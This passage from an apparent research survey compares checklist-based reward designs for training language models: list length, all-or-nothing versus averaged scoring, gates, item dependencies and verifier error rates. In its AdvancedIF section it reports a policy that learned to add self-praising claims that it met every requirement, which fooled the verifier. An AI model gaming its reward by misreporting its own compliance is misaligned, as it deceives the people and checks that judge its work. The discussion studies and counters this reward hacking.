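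The wording of the items had a larger effect than their number. When Tian and colleagues used the same three items for every action, exact match fell to 38.00, which is 4.8 points lower than with three items written for each action. That drop is more than twice the difference between the best and worst checklist lengths.

### What each added item costs

Asgari and colleagues varied checklist length without any training, by applying lists of different sizes to a fixed set of responses. A response passed only if it satisfied every item. Besides their invented cloud reports and RAGTruth, they used SummEdits, a set of summaries people had labelled as consistent or inconsistent with the source. The table gives percentages with Sonnet 5.5 as the judge. "None" means the judge gave an overall verdict without a list.

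| Responses and type of list | Items | Correct responses passed | Flawed responses caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud reports, hand-written | 2 | 95.8 | 52.1 |
| Cloud reports, hand-written | 4 | 95.8 | 74.0 |
| Cloud reports, hand-written | 6 | 95.8 | 100 |
| SummEdits, general items | None | 91.1 | 76.0 |
| SummEdits, general items | 3 | 86.3 | 77.4 |
| SummEdits, general items | 6 | 79.5 | 80.8 |
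| SummEdits, general items | 10 | 76.7 | 83.6 |
| RAGTruth, general items | None | 80.6 | 88.1 |
| RAGTruth, general items | 3 | 77.5 | 92.5 |
| RAGTruth, general items | 6 | 55.6 | 96.2 |
| RAGTruth, general items | 10 | 41.2 | 95.0 |

Lengthening the hand-written lists from two items to six caught every remaining flawed report and rejected no additional correct ones. But when Opus 5.5 generated the items for the same reports, longer lists rejected more correct reports. Only 20.8% of correct reports passed the first four items, and 2.1% passed the first eight.

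The general items fell between these extremes. On SummEdits, with lists of three and six items, the share of correct summaries accepted fell by more than the share of flawed ones caught rose. Going from six to ten items lowered the first rate and raised the second by the same amount. The average of the two rates fell from about 84% without a list to 80% with six or ten items. On RAGTruth, three items slightly improved that average, but ten lowered it to 68%. Extending the list from three to ten items rejected another 36% of the faithful responses and caught almost no additional flawed ones.

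Asgari and colleagues conclude that lengthening a checklist does no harm beyond that of the items added. But even small harms can add up when a response must pass every item. If each of ten items wrongly rejects 5% of correct responses and the errors are independent, only about 60% of correct responses pass all ten (0.95 to the power of ten), even though no single item would look faulty on inspection.

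The same multiplication worked on real lists. In 12 versions of the cloud-report lists, multiplying the items' separate pass rates within each environment predicted, to within two percentage points, the share of correct reports that passed. This suggests that wrong rejections on different items were close to independent, although the test provides little evidence about lists that pass nearly everything or almost nothing.

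Averaging avoids this buildup of wrong rejections. With the same ten items, a correct response would earn 0.95 on average, and adding equally accurate items would not change that. But averaging also weakens the effect of useful items. If only the sixth hand-written item catches a flaw, the all-must-pass rule rejects the report, whereas an average still gives it 5/6. The gain from 52.1% to 100% therefore shows the value of good coverage, but a policy trained on averaged verdicts would get only part of that benefit.

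### Tests written to tell answers apart

More verdicts also helped when each question was written to distinguish between two particular answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B, using rewards without human labels, to interpret people's behaviour, for example by judging whether a speaker in a video feels positive or negative.

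The policy gives several answers to the same question. For every pair of different answers, a frozen copy of the original model writes yes/no tests about the video or text that would support one answer over the other. If a compliment could be praise or sarcasm, one test might be whether the speaker's tone contradicts the words. The frozen model then checks which tests hold for the video or text. An answer's score is the share of its supporting tests that hold minus the share of its opposing tests that hold. The highest-scoring answer gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, apart from a small reward for correct format.

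Ong and colleagues measured the effect of checklist length by adding tests in random order and comparing the verdicts with human labels. As the number of tests rose from one to twelve, accuracy rose from 54% to 69% on sentiment and from 56% to 66% on detecting humour. A majority vote of eleven independent judgments, each right 56% of the time, would be right about 66% of the time. Accuracy on humour therefore rose about as much as it could if the tests' errors were independent, although the comparison is rough because a single test can leave two answers tied.

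These tests avoid much of the dilution in a checklist, where an added item often concerns something both responses already do. Each test concerns a difference between the two responses, so a longer list adds evidence about which to choose.

Most of the additional tests still have to point to the right answer. When at most 20% of the tests for an example pointed to a wrong answer, the combined verdict was correct for 96% of sentiment examples and all humour examples. When 20–40% did, it was correct for 87% of sentiment examples and 86% of humour examples. Accuracy fell much further once about half of the tests were misleading.

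Conflicting tests can also cancel the reward. If answers tie for the highest score, the method adds up to two more tests for the tied answers. If the tie remains, no answer gets a reward, so the policy learns nothing about the content from that group. This wastes some samples but avoids rewarding an arbitrary choice.

Other comparisons suggest that writing tests for specific differences also matters in training. On sentiment, about 65–85% of the variation in reward within groups separated correct from incorrect answers, compared with 30–36% for two checklist-based rewards, including the one by Gunjal and colleagues. In a separate experiment, Ong and colleagues wrote tests for each answer on its own and rewarded the answer if it passed most of them. Accuracy on PrefEval, a benchmark of following a user's earlier preferences, was 68.51% with these tests and 77.77% with tests that compared pairs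 of answers. Each figure comes from a single run.

The accuracy gains from one to twelve tests do not establish that training with more tests produces a better policy, because training used a set number for each task. Training began with six tests in each direction for humour, three for sentiment and one for PrefEval. Yet PrefEval improved most, from 44.72% to 75.38% averaged over three runs, while sentiment and humour each gained about six points. A large gain therefore did not require a long list, although PrefEval also differs from the other tasks in being text-only and often stating the relevant preference outright.

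## Other ways to combine the verdicts

An average gives a failed item only 1/K of the reward, so on a long list a policy loses little by failing one. The strictest alternative multiplies the verdicts:

R = v₁ × v₂ × … × v_K

The reward is 1 if the verifier approves every item and 0 otherwise. With accurate verdicts, this all-or-nothing reward equals strict success, but it can give every response in a GRPO group the same reward, leaving no differences to learn from. Suppose a policy satisfies each item with probability 0.8, independently of the others, and the verifier makes no mistakes.

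| Items (K) | Chance that a response is complete | Chance that none of eight responses is complete |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 17% | 23% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 91% |

With 20 items, a trainer would have to sample about 60 responses per prompt for an even chance of at least one success. Averaging the 20 items would almost never give all eight responses the same reward.

Multiplication also compounds the verifier's errors, because a response that satisfies every item gets no reward if the verifier wrongly rejects one of them. The figures in the next table are not reported by Dash and colleagues, but are calculated from the item error rates they measured for GPT-OSS-20B, assuming independent errors.

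| Items (K) | Complete response approved | Near miss approved | Separation, all-or-nothing | Separation, averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67% | 22% | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| 8 | 34% | 11% | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| 30 | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.08 | 0.23 |

All-or-nothing scoring separates the two responses slightly better on lists of up to five items, and averaging does better on longer lists. All-or-nothing scoring can also reward incomplete responses. If a policy satisfies each of eight items with probability 0.8, GPT-OSS-20B would approve all eight items for about 11% of the policy's responses, and only 54% of those responses would satisfy all eight.

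With a more accurate verifier, one with a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.95, the all-or-nothing rule has a larger separation than averaging. The separation is 1.97 compared with 1.59 on eight items, and 0.99 compared with 0.85 on thirty.

### An all-or-nothing reward with a trained verifier

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, compared the two rules directly in training. Working mainly at Meta, they trained the company's Llama 4 Maverick model to follow complicated instructions. Their benchmark, also called AdvancedIF, has 1,645 conversations in three categories:

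- 402 single requests with many explicit instructions, averaging 7.4 items
- 736 conversations in which earlier turns contain some of the instructions, averaging 6.1 items
- 507 conversations with a system prompt (standing instructions that apply to the whole conversation), averaging 9.8 items

Human experts wrote the prompts and checklists, and kept only prompts that a model had failed. OpenAI's o3-mini judges the answers, and an answer gets credit only if it satisfies every checklist item.

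For training, He and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Maverick to write checklists and another to act as the verifier. Human annotators had marked whether responses satisfied each item and explained why. They first trained the verifier to imitate these judgments on about 5,000 prompts. They then used reinforcement learning on about 14,000 more, with a reward equal to the share of the verifier's verdicts that matched the annotators'. On held-out examples, the verifier's F1 score for agreement with humans rose from 0.515 to 0.656 after imitation and to 0.728 after reinforcement learning, about the same as o3-mini's 0.723.

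In early runs, the policy learned to add sentences claiming that its response met every requirement, which misled the verifier. He et al. therefore added two items to every training checklist. One requires that the response contain no such claims, and the other requires that its last sentence not be cut off.

They then compared three rewards: all-or-nothing, the share of items approved, and the average of the two. The table shows the percentage of test responses that satisfied every item.

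| Reward in training | Complex requests | Earlier turns | System prompts | Printed average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All-or-nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Mixed | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 |
| Share of items | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |

All-or-nothing scoring raised the average by 6.7 points, while scoring by the share of items met raised it by 2.2. Given the number of test prompts, the difference between two such averages has a standard error of at most about 1.8 points, so the choice of prompts alone is unlikely to explain the 4.5-point difference. But training runs also vary by chance, and He and colleagues give only one figure per reward.

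The category scores are harder to trust. Rewarding the share of items satisfied scored higher than all-or-nothing scoring in the earlier-turns category, by 64.4 to 56.4, but left the policy 10.9 points below the untrained model on complex requests. In every other result that He and colleagues report, including those for other companies' models, the score for complex requests is higher than the score for earlier turns, so the two scores for this reward may have been swapped. If so, it scored lower than all-or-nothing scoring in all three categories, and its average is unchanged.

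The mixed row also contains an error in the version of 26 November 2025. Its three category scores average 52.8, but the printed average is 55.7. That is also the score for complex requests, so one of the two may be a copying mistake. If the average is right, the score for complex requests should be about 64.3, and the mixed reward ranks between the other two. If the category scores are right, the mixed reward did worst. All-or-nothing scoring has the best average in both cases.

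### Why this differs from the Command R7B result

Dash and colleagues gained 10 to 11 points over the untrained model with checklist rewards that give partial credit. They did not train a policy on an all-or-nothing combination of the item verdicts, but their closest comparison used one overall verdict, which did worse than the checklist with the smaller verifier and about equally well with the larger one. Their results therefore show that partial credit can train a policy well, but not that it beats all-or-nothing scoring of the same items. So they do not necessarily conflict with the weak result here for the share of items passed.

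The tests also differ. AdvancedIF scores all-or-nothing, and He and colleagues suggest that their strict reward did best partly because it matches the test. A policy that satisfied nine of ten items on every prompt would score zero on AdvancedIF, although a user might find many of its answers useful. He and colleagues don't report the share of items that each policy satisfied, so the policy trained on that share may have improved on it. On IFEval, more than half the prompts have a single constraint, and for those prompts the strict reward and the share of items satisfied are the same.

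Maverick was also strong enough to learn from a strict reward. If its chance of completing each prompt were 51%, its average on the test, all eight responses in a group would be incomplete only 0.3% of the time. Prompts vary in difficulty, so the true figure is higher, but sparse rewards were probably a small problem. A weaker policy or a longer checklist could reverse the result.

He and colleagues also suggest that the share of items may be a noisier reward than all-or-nothing, because the verifier can be wrong about each item. The arithmetic above supports this only if the verifier is accurate. With error rates like GPT-OSS-20B's, the all-or-nothing reward would be noisier on lists this long. An F1 score of 0.728 doesn't determine sensitivity and specificity separately, so we can't tell from it which case applies.

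The two added items may also be part of the explanation. Under the all-or-nothing rule, a response that contains self-praise gets no reward if the verifier detects it. Under averaging, with seven items plus these two, the response loses only a ninth of the reward. If the self-praise also led the verifier to pass two items that the response failed, the response would gain two ninths, for a net gain of one ninth. He and colleagues do not report whether this happened, but the added items protect the reward much better when each can reduce it to zero.

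### A jump in reward at completion

Partial credit and a strong incentive to finish can go together. The algorithm that Dash and colleagues give for self-verification scales partial credit by a factor β and pays the full reward only for a complete list. With s for the share of items that the verifier approves:

- R = 1 if s = 1
- R = β × s if s < 1

Setting β to 0 gives the all-or-nothing rule, and setting it to 1 gives the plain average. The mixed reward in AdvancedIF is the same rule with β = 0.5, because an incomplete response earns half the share of items it passes and a complete one earns 1.

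The next table shows the GRPO advantages for the earlier group of four responses to an eight-item prompt, assuming every verdict is correct.

| Items satisfied | Average (β = 1) | β = 0.5 | All-or-nothing (β = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | +1.15 | +1.70 | +1.73 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.23 | −0.41 | −0.58 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.23 | −0.41 | −0.58 |
| 5 of 8 | −1.61 | −0.88 | −0.58 |

With β = 0.5, training lowers the probability of the near misses, but not as much as it lowers the probability of the response that fails three items. In this group, the near misses get a negative advantage whenever β is below 0.89.

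When a group contains no complete response, every reward is β times the share of items satisfied. GRPO cancels this common factor, so the advantages are the same as under plain averaging for any β above zero. This solves the problem of empty groups, but a small β therefore does not weaken partial credit on the prompts where complete responses are rarest. Shang and colleagues' warning about policies that get stuck on a mediocre output still applies to those prompts.

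The verifier's errors also affect the jump, because one wrong verdict can remove it or grant it. With GPT-OSS-20B's error rates, β = 0.5 gives a separation of 0.73 on three items, 0.44 on eight and 0.17 on thirty. This is slightly better than either pure rule on the two shorter lists, and between the two rules on the longest.

The rule needs no extra verifier calls, only a choice of β, and there is little evidence on how to choose it. The mixed row in AdvancedIF is the only comparison here that isolates the jump, and its misprint makes it unclear whether the jump helped. Dash and colleagues do not give a value for β or compare different values. They define the reward for their other runs in general terms and call the plain share of items "the simplest case", so a jump may also have contributed to their main results.

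### Gates on essential items

A jump at completion treats every item as equally necessary. If some items matter much more than others, a gate can make the reward depend on those alone. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* applies this idea to models that answer questions about images. The checklist writer marks each item as essential or additional, and the reward is a weighted sum multiplied by a gate m:

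R = m × Σ_k w_k s_k

Here w_k is an item's weight and s_k its score, between 0 and 1. The gate is 0 if any essential item scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential items score at least 0.5 but less than 1. Otherwise it is 1. A separate gate removes the reward when a response has faults such as repetition loops or mixed languages.

In the Paris example, the dull but complete response and the lively one that used "travel" both earned 0.75 when the checklist included the unnecessary item about being engaging. If the three real requirements are marked essential and the extra item is marked additional, the complete response still earns 0.75, but the lively one earns 0.

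A gate can also remove useful differences in score. In the earlier acidosis case, one response recommended a dangerous dose and another recommended a safe dose without explanation. Each satisfied only one of the essential items, so a gate would give both zero. The dangerous response would no longer score higher, but the policy would not learn that the safe one was better.

The published method also stretches each item's scores within a group before applying the gate, so that small differences count for more. If every response scores above a threshold on an item, the lowest score becomes 0.5 and the highest becomes 1. Suppose a group's graded scores on each of two essential transcription items range from 0.92 to 0.99. By the formulas, any response below the best on both items would count as only partly satisfying them, and would earn nothing. Yes/no verdicts avoid this problem because stretching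 leaves 0 and 1 unchanged.

The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B on three datasets and compared their full method with a reward based only on checking the final answer. The scores are averages over 15 benchmarks. The untrained model scored 73.5.

| Training data | Final-answer check | Full method |
|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 |

The gains of 0.8 to 1.7 points can't be attributed to the gate, because the full method also adds checklists, stretched scores and a specially trained verifier, and no experiment removes only the gate. For both rewards, the researchers also chose the best checkpoint by its average on the same 15 benchmarks. The closest direct test of a strict gate is ProRubric's grouping, described earlier, where graded credit within each group worked about as well.

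The main drawback of a gate is that a single false rejection can fail a complete response. With GPT-OSS-20B's item sensitivity, a complete response would pass a gate 76% of the time if the gate had two essential items, and 67% of the time if it had three. The verifier in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* was much more accurate. It matched labels from a panel of stronger models on 95.0% of items, but it matched them on every item in only 87.3% of checklists, which had about three items each.

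### Items that depend on other items

Sometimes a failed item should cancel the credit for a few related items without affecting the rest. For example, a response should earn little for supporting its advice with evidence if the evidence is false. Similarly, a penalty for leaving out a medical disclaimer makes sense only if the response gives medical advice.

*CM2* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) used a strict version of this rule to train agents that call software tools over several turns of conversation. Each checklist item can have other items as prerequisites. In one example, a van costs more than the user's $500 target, and the agent can earn credit for proposing cheaper options only after satisfying another item.

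A judge checks the whole list after every step. An item adds its weight to the reward at step s only if all of these conditions hold:

- the agent had not satisfied the item before step s
- the agent has satisfied it after step s
- the agent had already satisfied every prerequisite before step s

The rule rewards doing things in the right order, but read literally, the formula gives no credit for an item that the agent satisfies in the same step as its prerequisite. An agent that handles both in one well-planned action would earn less than one that takes two steps.

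An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 26.8 on τ²-Bench, a test of customer-service agents, compared with 18.4 after supervised fine-tuning on the same data. On ToolSandbox, another test of tool use, it scored 68.2 compared with 55.3. These gains come from the whole method, and the prerequisites' share is unknown because no ablation removes them. The ablations vary GRPO group size and whether credit goes to single steps, turns or whole conversations. With credit for single steps, the model improved faster at first but collapsed earlier and more severely, so Zhang and colleagues assigned one reward to the whole conversation.

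GPT-5 wrote the checklists, including the prerequisites, for about $0.10 per conversation. The judge also has to run at every step, because a single check at the end would not show the order in which the agent satisfied the items. The full training run took 680 hours on 64 GPUs, although most of that compute was unrelated to the prerequisites.

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, tested the effect of dependencies directly, and used a softer rule. Their method, GEAR, reduces the credit for an item when its condition probably fails. A language model reads the prompt and the checklist once, before training, and marks which items depend on which. For each item i, the verifier's score sᵢ becomes an adjusted score aᵢ:

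aᵢ = sᵢ × product over its conditions j of (aⱼ + (1 − aⱼ) × λⱼ)

The retention factor λ is the share of the score that an item keeps when its condition clearly fails. Lv and colleagues set it to 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 for a condition that determines whether the item applies. The reward is the weighted sum of the adjusted scores, divided by the total of the positive weights. If every λ is 1, the reward is the ordinary weighted sum.

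Suppose a response scores 0.9 for using evidence but 0.1 for factual accuracy. If factual accuracy is a strong prerequisite, the adjusted score for using evidence is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.25. With a weak prerequisite, it would be 0.58. A strict rule would give zero, even if the verifier had misjudged the facts.

Lv and colleagues trained two models with GRPO and changed only how the reward combines the scores. The table gives the average over benchmarks in medicine, writing and law. In the row with rewritten items, they wrote each condition into the items that depend on it and kept the ordinary weighted sum.

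| Combination rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Strict dependencies | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Weighted sum, rewritten items | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| Soft dependencies (GEAR) | 72.6 | 73.9 |

The main comparison averages three training runs per rule. The soft rule gained 6.2 and 7.3 points over the weighted sum with the two models, while the strict rule lost about 2.5 points with each. More than half of the average gain came from rewriting the items, which is simpler and doesn't change the combination rule.

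GEAR's improvement depends on connecting the right items and does not come merely from reducing some of the scores. On the medical benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B scored 56.7 with the weighted sum and 62.9 with GEAR. It scored 55.8 when the researchers connected items at random, and 60.4 when they used the correct connections but a single λ for all of them.

Qwen models provided both the training verdicts and the main test scores, which could have favoured some policies. But GEAR also scored 5.4 to 6.3 points higher than the weighted sum under each benchmark's own evaluation method, which used other judges. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of responses, people preferred GEAR's in 72.9% of the pairs that were not ties. They judged how well the responses met the checklist, not whether the facts were correct.

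The strict version failed because it discards too much legitimate credit. Lv and colleagues collected 300 cases that people had labelled. Where the condition really held, the strict rule preserved 23% of the dependent items' credit, and GEAR preserved 65%. Where the condition failed, GEAR let through about an eighth as much credit as the weighted sum. Making the soft rule stricter reduced this false credit further but lowered the benchmark scores.

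This result is consistent with the success of all-or-nothing scoring in AdvancedIF. He and colleagues used a verifier trained on human labels and a test that required every item. Lv and colleagues used Qwen3-8B as the verifier and benchmarks with graded scores, so responses were more likely to lose credit they deserved, and losing it did more harm. The result also doesn't test a gate on essential items, because Lv and colleagues' strict rule cancels only the dependent items and keeps the rest of the reward.

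GEAR adds about 4 milliseconds per response after the verdicts are made. Its larger drawback is that it relies on correct dependencies. In an audit of 180 dependencies, people judged 91.7% to be valid, but nobody measured how many the model had missed. The formula also can't express alternatives, such as letting a response satisfy either of two items.

### Items with unequal gains

Even independent items can have unequal influence if the verifier judges some of them better than others. Fan and colleagues call this a gain imbalance. For yes/no verdicts, an item's gain is its informativeness α′.

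If a trainer knows each item's error rates, a correction can restore equal influence:

R = (1/K) × Σ_k (v_k − (1 − q′_k)) / α′_k

On average, this reward equals the true share of items satisfied. As explained earlier, GRPO cancels a correction that uses the same error rates for every item. It doesn't cancel this one, because dividing by different gains changes the items' relative weights.

Dividing by the gain amplifies noise. Suppose the verifier's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.95 on two items and both 0.60 on the third, so the gains are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. Dividing by 0.2 multiplies the third item's noise by five. The table shows the separation between a complete response and a near miss on this list, assuming independent errors.

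| Item that the near miss fails | Plain average | Corrected for gain |
|---|---|---|
| One with a gain of 0.9 | 1.10 | 0.29 |
| The one with a gain of 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.29 |

The correction makes the two failures equally easy to detect, but mostly by making the clear failure much harder to detect. It barely helps with the item that the verifier judges badly, because changing a verdict's weight can't add information to it.

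In Fan and colleagues' ranking experiment, Mistral-7B was 12.6 points less accurate when the uneven gains favoured the worse response than when they favoured the better one. A correction might recover fewer points than that in training, where the added noise affects every update.

The gains are also hard to estimate. A trainer needs reliably labeled examples that satisfy each item and others that fail it, but most checklist items belong to a single prompt. An estimate based on a few responses can be badly wrong, and if the true gain is close to zero, a small error in the estimate greatly changes the item's weight.

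By contrast, the analysis by Yazdani and colleagues gives more weight to items whose verdicts distinguish responses sharply. Extra weight on reliable items reduces noise but lets the policy neglect requirements that the verifier judges poorly. Rewording a vague item can reduce this tradeoff, because a clearer item has a higher gain and needs less correction.
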